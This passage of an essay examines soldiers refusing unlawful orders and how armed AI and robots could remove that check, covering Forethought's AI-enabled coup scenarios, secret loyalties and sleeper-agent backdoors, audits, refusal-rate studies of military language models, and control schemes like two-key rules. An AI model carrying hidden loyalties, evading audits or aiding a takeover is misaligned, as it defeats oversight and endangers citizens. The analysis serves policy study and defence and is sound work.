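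Hong Jang-won, then deputy head of the intelligence service, is on trial too. Won had praised him for not carrying out Yoon's order to help arrest politicians. His case was still at an early stage in December 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. An officer who gets such an order in the next crisis can't be sure whether he will be decorated or prosecuted for stalling.

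| Case | Who held back | What it cost them | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 1989 | Some militiamen; local party and police leaders | Little, because the government soon fell | Probably, together with the size of the crowd |
| Beijing, 1989 | General Xu | Five years in prison, expulsion from the party and exile | No; the army went in without him |
| Seoul, 2024 | Officers and officials at several levels, many by stalling | Honours for 15; trials for two whose conduct is in dispute | Yes, together with citizens and lawmakers |

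Timing seems to explain much of the difference. Xu refused 16 days before the killing, while Kim refused with the helicopters waiting, when nobody had time to find another airspace controller. A refusal protects people when the person refusing is hard to replace in time, or when so many others also refuse that no replacements are left.

### Do defections decide who wins?

Three cases that historians remember may not be typical. To look for a general pattern, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Most of the campaigns tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Chenoweth and Stephan recorded whether each one was mainly violent or nonviolent, whether it achieved its goal, and whether the government's security forces defected. They counted it as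 defection only if the forces failed to carry out orders on a large scale, so Xu's refusal alone would not have qualified.

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns that brought about defections were 46 times more likely to succeed than those that did not.

That number makes sense only as a ratio of odds, because a campaign with a 30 per cent chance can't become 46 times more likely to succeed. Its odds are 30 to 70, and multiplying them by 46 gives about 20 to 1. The chance of success therefore rises from 30 to 95 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

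The link between soldiers' defections and a campaign's success is also hard to interpret, because soldiers may abandon a government when they see that it is about to fall. In that case, the campaign's success causes the defections as much as the defections cause its success. A huge crowd could also cause both. Researchers can account for crowd size by comparing campaigns of similar size, but it is much harder to rule out that soldiers defected because they expected the government to fall. Researchers also depend on histories written afterwards, and historians of successful revolutions have more reason to look for the moment when the army changed sides.

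A record of who did what and when can help show whether soldiers defected because the other side was already winning. Kim was not joining the winning side, because he first turned the helicopters away at 22:46, 19 minutes after the declaration, when nobody could have known who would win. But most of the 323 campaigns lack a record that precise, so the statistics show that defection and success go together but not how much of the success defection caused.

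### How AI could replace a coup's human supporters

If rulers need soldiers' cooperation, a ruler who could do without soldiers would be much harder to stop. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The AI they have in mind surpasses the best human experts at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that do a soldier's whole job. They wrote in April 2025 that such systems were far beyond what existed, but plausible within five to ten years.

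They identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty** means that an AI system obeys one leader rather than an institution or the law. The loyalty is open. An army might deliberately buy robots that put the president's orders first.
- **Secret loyalty** means that an AI system appears to serve its institution while it really serves someone else. The head of an AI company, for example, could have such a loyalty built into a system that later helps to design military robots. The robots would pass the army's tests and wait for his order.
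- **Exclusive access** means that a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan a takeover, hack an army's robots or design weapons in secret.

The factors can reinforce each other. An executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal to him can order it to build hidden loyalties into the next generation, with no human engineers who might notice. Davidson and his co-authors point to experiments with "sleeper agents", AI models that behave well until a particular cue appears. In one, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. Hiding a political loyalty in a robot army would be far more difficult, and Forethought accepts that such deception was still basic and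 easy to discover in 2025.

The simplest route to a coup requires only singular loyalty:

1. An army replaces many of its soldiers with autonomous robots. It hurries, because a rival is doing the same or a war seems close.
2. Designers have to settle whose orders count. The head of state is often formally the commander-in-chief, so he can ask for the robots' obedience without sounding like a plotter. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and leave it unclear which comes first.
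3. The head of state orders the robots to occupy the parliament. He has no officers to win over beforehand, and so nobody who might report him.
4. The robots hold the important buildings, and he announces that he is in charge. The rest of the army stays in its barracks.
5. He gradually replaces officials, police and workers with AI systems, so that strikes and resignations stop hurting him.

Davidson thinks that current American law might allow the second step, in which the military programs robots simply to follow the president, and that few people would notice the danger at the time. A later president could exploit this gap in the rules even if the one who bought the robots never thought of a coup.

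The fourth step sounds the least plausible, since most of the army might oppose the coup. When Filan raised this objection in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson answered with a theory from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. A plotter therefore has to convince the army that he has already won. He captures the radio station, announces that the generals support him, and relies on nobody contradicting him. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of a force could be enough if the rest did nothing.

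A similar night in Seoul would have gone differently with robots. Software that checked only whether the helicopters had valid authorisation would have cleared them at 22:46, and they would have landed at about 23:00 instead of 23:40. The robots on board would have had two hours to clear the building before the vote, and people behind the doors would not have made them hang back. Thousands of citizens would still have come, but citizens can block a vehicle only if its driver is unwilling to run them over.

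### A government that no longer needs its people

People can lose this protection even if nobody plans a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments serve their people partly because they need their help. A state needs workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out its policies, and soldiers and police to enforce its laws. Even a dictator needs enough of them to be willing to cooperate.

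Security forces are a particularly strong tie between a government and its people in this account, because their members come from the population they control and have neighbours and relatives in it. If the public comes to hate the government, some police and soldiers will too, and the ruler has to worry about whether they will obey. Once machines do the policing, public anger no longer weakens the force meant to contain it. Each replacement may seem sensible at the time, since robots cost less or keep officers out of danger. But even a well-meaning government that still holds elections loses one of its practical reasons to listen to the public.

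Forethought makes a related comparison with countries that live off oil. Governments that get their money from oil rather than from taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable, and a government that lived off taxes on a few AI companies might become less accountable too. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. That suggests a country would be wise to settle who controls its robots before it depends on them.

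### Who still has to cooperate?

Today's armed robots still depend heavily on people. Around 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts, to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Robots also need fuel, spare parts and software updates, and will eventually stop working if the people who provide these refuse to do so.

Refusal that works only "eventually" may come too late, though. Yoon's martial law lasted six hours. A mechanics' strike might ground a fleet in a week, which could weaken a ruler who had already won but would not save a parliament on the night of a coup. Most of the 168 people would also not know what the aircraft was about to do. To stop an order by refusing, a person needs to know about it, be able to delay it, and be in place while refusing still matters. The operator of a remote-controlled weapon meets these conditions,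 but for an autonomous weapon on a long mission, it may be that only the commander and a few people who prepare the launch do.

Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 people, each with a 5 per cent chance of blocking it. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If the order has to pass through only three people, the chance rises to about 86 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. If they watch each other, as Singh believes, one early refusal could prompt many more, or the silence of the first few could lead the rest to comply. A ruler can also more easily pick a small group for its loyalty.

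Unlike soldiers, programmers could stop a coup long before it begins. They might notice that a robot is built to obey the president even when an order is illegal, and tell a newspaper. But there are few of them, and they have to judge the code without seeing the crowd it may one day be used against. Some would probably persuade themselves that no president would ever give such an order.

Davidson and his co-authors give two replies to the point about technicians. First, sufficiently advanced AI would replace the technicians as well. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 once factories make enough of them, although robots would first have to become much more capable. Second, an army could become dangerous to its own country while humans still did most of its jobs, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions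 when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### Would the other soldiers stand aside?

The second reply applies less well to robots than it first seems to. In Singh's theory, a battalion outside the parliament is convincing partly because its soldiers have chosen a side, which suggests that others will too. If everyone knew that robots always obeyed the president, their presence would be no evidence of what the army's remaining human soldiers wanted. Soldiers might also be much more willing to shoot at a robot than at a comrade.

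Robots have offsetting advantages for a plotter. They won't change sides if opinion turns against him, and they can fire on soldiers as readily as soldiers can fire on them. A ruler with exclusive access to powerful AI could also break into military communications and make the generals appear to support him. If the robots' loyalty had been secret, nobody would know until the last moment how many of them were his. Open loyalty to one person therefore seems less likely than secret loyalty to paralyse the rest of the army, but it is far easier to create.

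The steps in the argument do not all have the same kind of support.

| Step | What supports it | Evidence or forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by soldiers can stop a ruler | Leipzig, Seoul and the statistics on defection | Evidence, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
| A small force can take over if the rest stands aside | Past coups, mostly outside established democracies | Evidence about human soldiers; a forecast for robots |
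| Armies will use robots that replace soldiers entirely | Military competition | Forecast |
| The robots will put one leader's orders first | Leaders' incentives and vague rules | Forecast |
| Someone could hide a loyalty from the army's tests | Experiments with language models | Evidence for simple cases; a forecast for robot armies |
| A ruler could then do without workers and officials | Expected progress in AI and robotics | Forecast |

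A coup needs only some of the forecasts in the table's last four rows to come true. A ruler with openly loyal robots doesn't need a hidden loyalty, and he could seize power before he could do without workers. It's therefore a mistake to dismiss the risk of a coup because all four forecasts are unlikely to come true together. If each had a 50 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent.

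The forecasts also concern decisions governments have not yet made, which is a reason to take them seriously early. Forethought recommends, among other safeguards, that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

### Soldiers who obey, and soldiers who rebel

Human soldiers also have a terrible record. The men who fired on the crowds in Beijing could have refused, and so could the South Korean troops who killed well over a hundred people in Gwangju in 1980. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Yoon used the presidential security service to resist his lawful arrest weeks after the vote in Seoul. His guards could also have stood aside from the start.

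Soldiers who can disobey a tyrant can also disobey an elected government. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which military or other elites seized power by force or the threat of it. A president whose generals are planning to arrest him would be much safer with robots that obeyed him, and so would the voters if they had elected him.

The value of that exchange depends on the country. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies are fairly secure against military coups but less secure against executive coups, in which a head of state removes the limits on his own power step by step. In a mature democracy, obedient robots would protect against a military coup, which is already unlikely, but they would also replace soldiers who might refuse to help a president stay in office illegally. The exchange looks better in countries where the army overthrows the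 government every few years. But those governments would also have the strongest motive to buy the robots, and their courts would often be the least able to restrain a leader who controlled them.

Robots could in principle be designed for something between obedience to one leader and freedom to mutiny, such as requiring several officials to agree or refusing orders that break the law. If that worked reliably, they might be better than soldiers, because they would not panic or join a massacre out of hatred. But they would refuse only what somebody had taught them to recognise. Kim did not need a rule about martial law, because he noticed that pilots who wanted to cross the capital at night could not say why.

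### Whom do soldiers refuse to shoot?

The forces in Leipzig, Beijing and Seoul faced their own country's people. Many of the militiamen in Leipzig were coworkers of the marchers. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who was ordered in Seoul to drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens, later testified that he owed obedience only on missions to defend the nation and its people, according to Won.

The farmer under a foreign patrol route isn't one of those people. Soldiers sometimes protect foreigners from their own side. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had about ten people flown out. But other American soldiers killed several hundred villagers that day, and few refused to take part. The Russian drone operators at Kherson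 could see a woman on a bicycle and attacked her anyway.

An army that replaces its soldiers with obedient robots therefore takes more protection from its own citizens than from the farmer, who could never count on a foreign soldier's conscience. He does lose the occasional soldier like Thompson. The robots' use at home may also make him less safe, because a government that no longer fears its own soldiers has less reason to worry about what they and their families think of a war abroad.

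## How can a robot be kept from carrying out an unlawful order?

Designers could try to make robots refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are required to do. Alternatively, they could leave the robots obedient and divide control over them, so that nobody can give an unlawful order alone. Dividing control is the older idea, because nuclear weapons raised the same problem in the 1950s.

### What a soldier has to refuse

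Soldiers have to obey orders, and many who committed crimes have pleaded that they only did as they were told. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows that defence for a war crime only if the accused had a legal duty to obey, the accused did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

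Israeli judge Benjamin Halevy gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order. In October 1956, Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work and did not know that a curfew had begun. Halevy convicted several of the policemen and wrote that a warning flies like a black flag above a manifestly unlawful order, so a soldier can recognize one without legal training.

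The test covers only the clearest cases. A soldier who merely suspects that an order is unlawful is usually expected to obey it, and countries differ on which orders a soldier may refuse. American soldiers may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German soldiers need not obey one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a future robot should refuse more orders than this, including those that break its army's rules of engagement (instructions on when to fire) or seem immoral. Such a robot would protect more people, but its owners would also have much more room to disagree about which orders it should refuse.

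### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could treat civilians better than soldiers do, designed a mechanism for refusal in the late 2000s. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that closes a steam engine's valve when the engine runs too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works roughly like this:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
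2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks that the robot's orders and rules of engagement actually require the attack. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for a combination in which this harm is acceptable given the target's military importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

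Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. One was based on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in rows at a funeral. US officers held fire because their rules protected cemeteries, and in the simulation the governor also held fire.

The governor could do so only because someone had marked the cemetery on its map. Someone also has to enter a value for the target's military importance, and the governor allows more civilian deaths when that value is higher. An officer who wants a strike approved may be able to get it by changing this information, without changing the rules.

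### Law-following AI

Arkin's approach requires programmers to translate the law into code in advance. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that this is no longer necessary, because today's AI models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. They propose that AI agents serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught would harm its principal too much.

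O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The order is unlawful even if the courts would not let anyone prosecute a president for giving it. Human officers might refuse because they fear prison, but an AI agent can't go to prison, so its designers would have to build in some other reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to require proof that an agent follows the law before giving it a sensitive job. They also suggest computer chips that would run only certified agents.

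Their proposal concerns agents that work through computers. They largely set robotics aside, though they mention that such agents might operate military drones. The assassination is also an easy case in one respect, because the agents know what the president is asking for, whereas a commander who wants a massacre is more likely to lie about the facts.

### An order to fire on a crowd

Suppose armed robots are guarding a parliament during a political crisis, and several thousand people gather outside. The commander tells the robots that an armed attack is under way and orders them to fire on the crowd. Some use of force may be lawful if he is telling the truth, but if he is lying, he has ordered mass murder, and the lie can't be detected from the wording of his message.

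| What the robot would need to know | Where it might find out | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Are people in the crowd armed? | Its own cameras | The maker, by training the software to take flagpoles for rifles; attackers, by hiding their weapons |
| Has anyone fired? | Its microphones; reports from other robots | Someone who fires from a rooftop to provoke a massacre; the commander, through false reports |
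| Is anyone about to be killed? | Its cameras; messages from guards inside | The commander, by inventing wounded guards |
| Would something milder work, such as shutting the gates? | Building plans; a list of available equipment | Whoever loads the plans and the list |
| Do the rules for policing or for war apply? | An official declaration | The head of state, by declaring a war that isn't happening |
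| May this commander give the order? | His credentials | An intruder who has stolen them |

A robot at a gate may have a better view than a commander at headquarters, so designers could have it rely on its own cameras when they contradict the commander's account. Trainers similarly teach guide dogs to disobey a command to step into the road when a car is coming, which works because the dog can see the car.

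In this example, the robot could refuse without working out whether the commander is lying. Even if there are ten gunmen in the crowd, the rules for policing don't let the robot fire on the people around them. It therefore only needs to recognise that most of the people it has been told to shoot are not visibly threatening anyone.

The commander could get around this by naming targets one at a time. He might report that a man in a red jacket is wearing a bomb, which the robot couldn't check because it can't see under the jacket. The robot might refuse to act on the twentieth such report, but by then it would have killed nineteen people.

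A human who depends on a machine for the facts has a similar problem. Walker-Munro (2023) argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that before anyone issues an order, military personnel must be able to take reasonable steps to check the information an autonomous system gives them. An officer who sees only red boxes labelled "armed" on a screen can't do that, so his power to refuse does little to protect the people in the boxes.

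### How often do language models refuse?

The published measurements come from language models that answer questions, not from robots that receive orders. Two from 2026 gave wildly different results.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. One question described a valuable target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer was that the attack could go ahead only if the harm was not excessive compared with the military advantage, and after feasible precautions.

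Most of the models never refused, and the highest refusal rate was about 1.7 per cent. Johns and colleagues regard even rare refusals as dangerous, because they tended to occur on important questions, such as when troops may fire. Words like "engage" seemed to trigger some of the refusals.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models for refusals, including three military ones. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops AI models for armed forces, and they believe a military model should never refuse a legitimate question. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that models were likely to refuse. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and another language model then judged whether the tested model had refused, dodged the question or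 lacked the knowledge.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Dodged | Blank, or lacked knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of questions explains most of the difference between the two tests. Johns and colleagues asked about written rules and checked their questions to avoid violent content, while the veterans looked for questions that would cause trouble. GPT-5 Mini correctly answered about 94 per cent of the questions from Johns and colleagues and refused about 95 per cent of those from the veterans.

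Neither test shows whether a model would refuse to commit a crime, because the researchers considered the questions legitimate and counted refusals as errors. A model that refuses nearly all military requests would presumably refuse to fire on the crowd, but it might also refuse to help a medic identify a nerve agent.

Trained refusals can also be fragile. After EdgeRunner modified its own model to reduce them, the model's refusal rate on the veterans' questions fell from 96.7 to 29 per cent. An army that controls its own copy of a model could weaken refusals that protect civilians in the same way.

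### The cost of a wrong refusal

A robot that wrongly refuses an order can get its own side killed. Suppose gunmen ambush a patrol from behind an ambulance, and the robot meant to protect the patrol won't fire because it has recognised the ambulance. The gunmen's allies will soon learn to use ambulances as cover.

When nearly all orders are lawful, even a low rate of false refusals can make most refusals wrong. Suppose an army gives its robots 10,000 orders to fire, of which 10 are manifestly unlawful. The robots refuse 9 of those 10, but they also refuse 1 per cent of the lawful orders, or about 100. Only about one refusal in twelve is then correct, and officers will get used to overriding refusals. If the robots wrongly refused just one lawful order in 10,000, about nine refusals in ten would be correct, and officers would have good reason to reconsider an order when a robot refused it.

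Designers could make a robot more ready to refuse an order when refusing would endanger fewer people. A robot that refuses to fire on people who aren't shooting at anyone usually puts few others in danger, while one that refuses during an ambush may get a patrol killed. But this would give commanders another reason to call a protest an armed attack, since the robot would then be less likely to refuse.

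### Whose law, and who can change it?

Lawyers disagree about what the law requires, particularly about how much harm to civilians is "excessive". O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an AI agent predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores the possibility of bribing the judge. But they point out that many rules binding a government never come before a court. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that almost no lawyer shares. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to present a consensus.

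These disagreements matter less if the robot refuses only manifestly unlawful orders. It takes no theory of proportionality to know that firing on people walking home is wrong. But whoever writes the rule gains a veto over the army. A supplier that wrote it on its own initiative would have trouble in the United States, where the D.C. Circuit has treated trained restrictions as a form of manipulation. If the defence ministry wrote the rule, it could also relax it.

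O'Keefe and colleagues worry that letting judges settle disputes over what a law means could let one district judge change how every law-following agent in the country interprets it. They suggest sending these disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

A leader could also change the law before giving the order. In Seoul in 2024, President Yoon's martial law decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. A robot that checked the latest decree would have found apparent authority to clear the Assembly building. The Constitutional Court did not rule against Yoon until four months later. O'Keefe and colleagues write that the US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, so a statute requiring robots to reject some of those interpretations might be unconstitutional.

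If changes to the robots' rules required parliament's approval and a thirty-day wait, a leader could not rewrite the rules on the night of a coup. A leader with a majority in parliament could still get a change approved and wait out the thirty days. Because the prohibitions on genocide and crimes against humanity come from international law, designers could prevent any national leader from changing them, but they would also have to prevent the leader from replacing the software.

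### Lawful orders that a person might refuse

A robot that followed the law perfectly could still kill people whom a soldier would have spared. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) points out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters but do not oblige them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had in his sights an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, because he didn't feel like shooting a man in that condition.

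Shany and Shereshevsky accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may be more precise and more law-abiding than soldiers. They object that such weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows. Designers could program some mercy into a robot, for instance by forbidding it to shoot anyone who is running away. But they would have to think of the situation in advance, and presumably nobody would have anticipated one like Orwell's, who held his fire partly because the enemy soldier was holding up his trousers as he ran.

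Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* presents the case for machines that disobey orders, then raises his own objection. A weapon might refuse to destroy a target because many civilians are nearby, much as a chatbot refuses to explain how to make mustard gas. Many people already favour this kind of refusal, perhaps without realising it. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that it would object less if they could.

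Holland Michel objects that stopping a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling him to follow it. A commander whose weapon blocks his unlawful orders can no longer deliberately choose to comply. Holland Michel considers the commander's conduct neither compliance nor a violation, but "some third thing".

The people in the crowd might reply that they don't mind what stops the robot from carrying out an unlawful order. A lock that keeps a drunk man's car from starting protects pedestrians even if it doesn't improve his character. Still, the loss of agency could have practical effects, because commanders who expect the robot to catch their mistakes may stop checking their own orders and assume that any order it doesn't refuse is permitted. If the robot misses one unlawful order in ten, a person may not have checked that order either.

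Some people want a machine to do more than refuse. An article published by War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, discusses whether a drone could do what the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did at My Lai, where he stood up to his own side's troops. Its author thinks such a "Thompson drone" is impossible today but increasingly plausible. A drone that may threaten its own army would need to be right far more often than one that merely holds fire, and an intruder could exploit the feature. A safer version could instead alert superiors, as Thompson also did that day when he reported the killings by radio.

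### Two people, two keys

Control can be divided between people, which doesn't require the machine to understand the law. An American land-based nuclear missile launches only if two officers turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another control centre has to do the same. The military also has a broader two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Each of the two must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

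Requiring several people to agree may have prevented a nuclear attack in 1962. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were harassing the Soviet submarine B-59, and its officers considered firing a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, Soviet procedures required the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, and he refused.

The American rule protects the public and the president from a rogue officer, but the president can still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

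An army could easily require two operators to approve each strike by a remote-controlled robot. This would help when one of them is careless or cruel and the other isn't. But if each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, adding a second operator only raises the chance of a refusal from 5 to just under 10 per cent. At Kherson, where Russian channels used music to celebrate attacks on cyclists, a second operator might have made little difference.

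A second key, meaning a second person's approval before a robot can act, would be a stronger safeguard if its holder reported to a different superior from the first. For a strike abroad, the holder could be a military lawyer whom the commander can't dismiss. For the use of robots inside the country, it could be someone appointed by parliament. The parliamentary appointee would protect the public from its own government, but a civilian abroad would still depend on two members of the army carrying out the strike.

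An autonomous weapon is harder to fit into this scheme. Two people can approve its launch, but neither of them approves the individual strikes.

### Locks that need a code

Around 1960, visiting members of the US Congress saw German aircraft in Europe loaded with American nuclear bombs. There was little more than a young American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a bomb from working until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

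The locks let the United States station nuclear weapons with its allies without giving the allies the ability to use them. They protect those who hold the codes against anyone who has a weapon but no code. A lock works only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this.

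A government could lock its robots in a similar way. They might be free to fire at the border but need a code from parliament to fire in the capital. In Seoul, a robot army with such a lock could still have surrounded the Assembly but not shot its way in.

Soldiers would worry that the code might not arrive during a real attack on the capital, especially if the attackers had killed the people who knew it. Giving copies to more people would reduce this risk but make the code easier to steal. The lock also depends on the robots locating themselves correctly, and someone might use false satellite signals to make robots in the capital register as being at the border. Like the two-person rule, this lock would protect citizens but not people across the border.

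### Suppliers who don't trust each other

Buying each fleet from a different supplier limits how many robots an intruder or a disloyal supplier can take over at once. An army could also install two suppliers' programs in every robot, one to choose the target and the other to check it, and let the robot fire only if both agree.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a supplier has hidden a disloyal instruction in its software. If two suppliers are independent, the chance that both have done so is 0.01 per cent. But either program can now block an attack by mistake. If each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of lawful attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will wrongly block about 2 per cent.

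The arrangement protects the government and its citizens from a treacherous supplier. It might also save an outsider whom one program misidentifies as a soldier, if the other program identifies that person correctly. It does not protect someone the commander wants dead when both programs identify that person correctly. A commander who controls purchasing can also replace a supplier whose software rejects orders too often.

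### Auditing a robot's loyalties

Before the army accepts a robot, an auditor can check it for a secret loyalty, but usually doesn't know what cue would trigger that loyalty. Even a million tests won't reveal it if the cue is a sentence that none of them contains.

Audits work better when auditors can examine more than a model's behavior. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. An army that wants a useful audit therefore needs the maker's training data as well as the finished robot, and makers tend to guard that data closely.

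The audit also has to cover the software that the robots actually run. A supplier could pass an inspection and later send out an update that makes the robots obey unlawful orders. To prevent this, the robots could accept only updates digitally signed by the auditors, though the auditors would then become attractive targets for bribery.

Loyalty audits protect whoever is supposed to control the robots. If an army has openly built its robots to obey the president, they will pass an audit for secret loyalties, because that loyalty isn't secret. Parliament would need an audit that tests whether the robots put the law before the president, and auditors whom the president can't appoint. Loyalty audits help the farmer even less, since a robot with no hidden loyalties will still attack him on its army's orders.

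### Records that somebody else keeps

Robots can record every order they receive, who sent it and what their cameras saw. Engineers can make such a log hard to alter unnoticed by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an order, the codes after it no longer match. The robot can also send copies to a court or a parliamentary committee, so that a record survives if the army loses or destroys its own.

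A log of orders gives a commander who fears prosecution a reason to obey the law, and it protects subordinates from taking the blame for orders they didn't give. It can also show what information the commander supplied, though not whether that information was false. If he told the robots that the crowd had rifles, the court can compare his message with pictures of the crowd.

A log deters people only if they expect someone to act on it. The Russian operators at Kherson published their own videos of attacks on civilians, apparently without fear of a Russian court. A foreign farmer's family could use the log only if the army had to hand it over and a court would hear their case.

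### What would an enemy need to see?

The farmer's own government might want to check the robots across the border for itself, as states have done with nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, which were arranged differently in the SS-20.

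Both sides could trust this method because it relied on a physical measurement that any trained expert could check. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods can't yet produce evidence about a model's future behaviour that experts everywhere would accept. A software update can also turn a robot into a different weapon as soon as the inspectors have left, whereas an SS-25 could not become an SS-20 overnight.

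To inspect each other's robots properly, two hostile states would need at least:

- a count of the robots and their weapons, which inspectors could probably manage today
- a way to prove which software each robot is running, using chips that neither side could secretly alter
- an agreed test of what that software does
- notice of every update, and time to examine it

Each army would also fear that inspectors might learn how to defeat its robots. Physical limits avoid much of this problem. An inspector who measures a drone's fuel tank can work out whether the drone could reach the farmer's valley, and doesn't need to see its code. Inspectors could also check, without seeing any code, whether both armies were obeying a treaty that required them to keep their robots fifty kilometres from the border.

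Neutral control would go further than inspection because it would let an outside party stop a robot from firing. The closest precedents fall well short of this. From 1958 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor nuclear missiles in England, each of which needed a British key and an American one. But the two countries were allies, and neither key belonged to anyone the missiles were aimed at. In the Sinai desert, American civilians ran a system of sensors between the Egyptian and Israeli armies from 1976 and reported what they detected to both sides, but they had no power over either army's weapons.

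A neutral body with a key to both sides' robots would need its own secure link to them, staff whom neither side could bribe or threaten, and hardware that kept the robots from firing without the body's consent. It should be able to block an attack but not order one, or it would become another controller the villagers had to fear. Few armies would let an outsider disarm them during an invasion. Two armies might accept the arrangement in a narrow strip along their border if both already wanted to avoid an accidental war there.

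Governments show little interest in such agreements. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and inspectors can count warheads much more easily than they can check code. A treaty also needs two parties with something to offer each other. If the farmer belongs to a minority in the country that flies the drones, he has no government to negotiate for him, and the neutral inspectors would need permission from the government flying the drones to enter the valley.

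## What does the law demand of those who control armed robots?

The laws of war already give civilians some protection, even in places no inspector can enter. Armies may attack only fighters and military targets, may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions to spare civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that these laws cover autonomous weapons even though no treaty deals with such weapons specifically.

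If an armed robot kills the farmer's brother in breach of these laws, a state may have to pay compensation and individuals may go to prison. Courts use different tests for state and individual liability, but both concern the people behind the machine, since the law treats a drone as a piece of equipment, like a rifle.

### When does a state answer for an attack?

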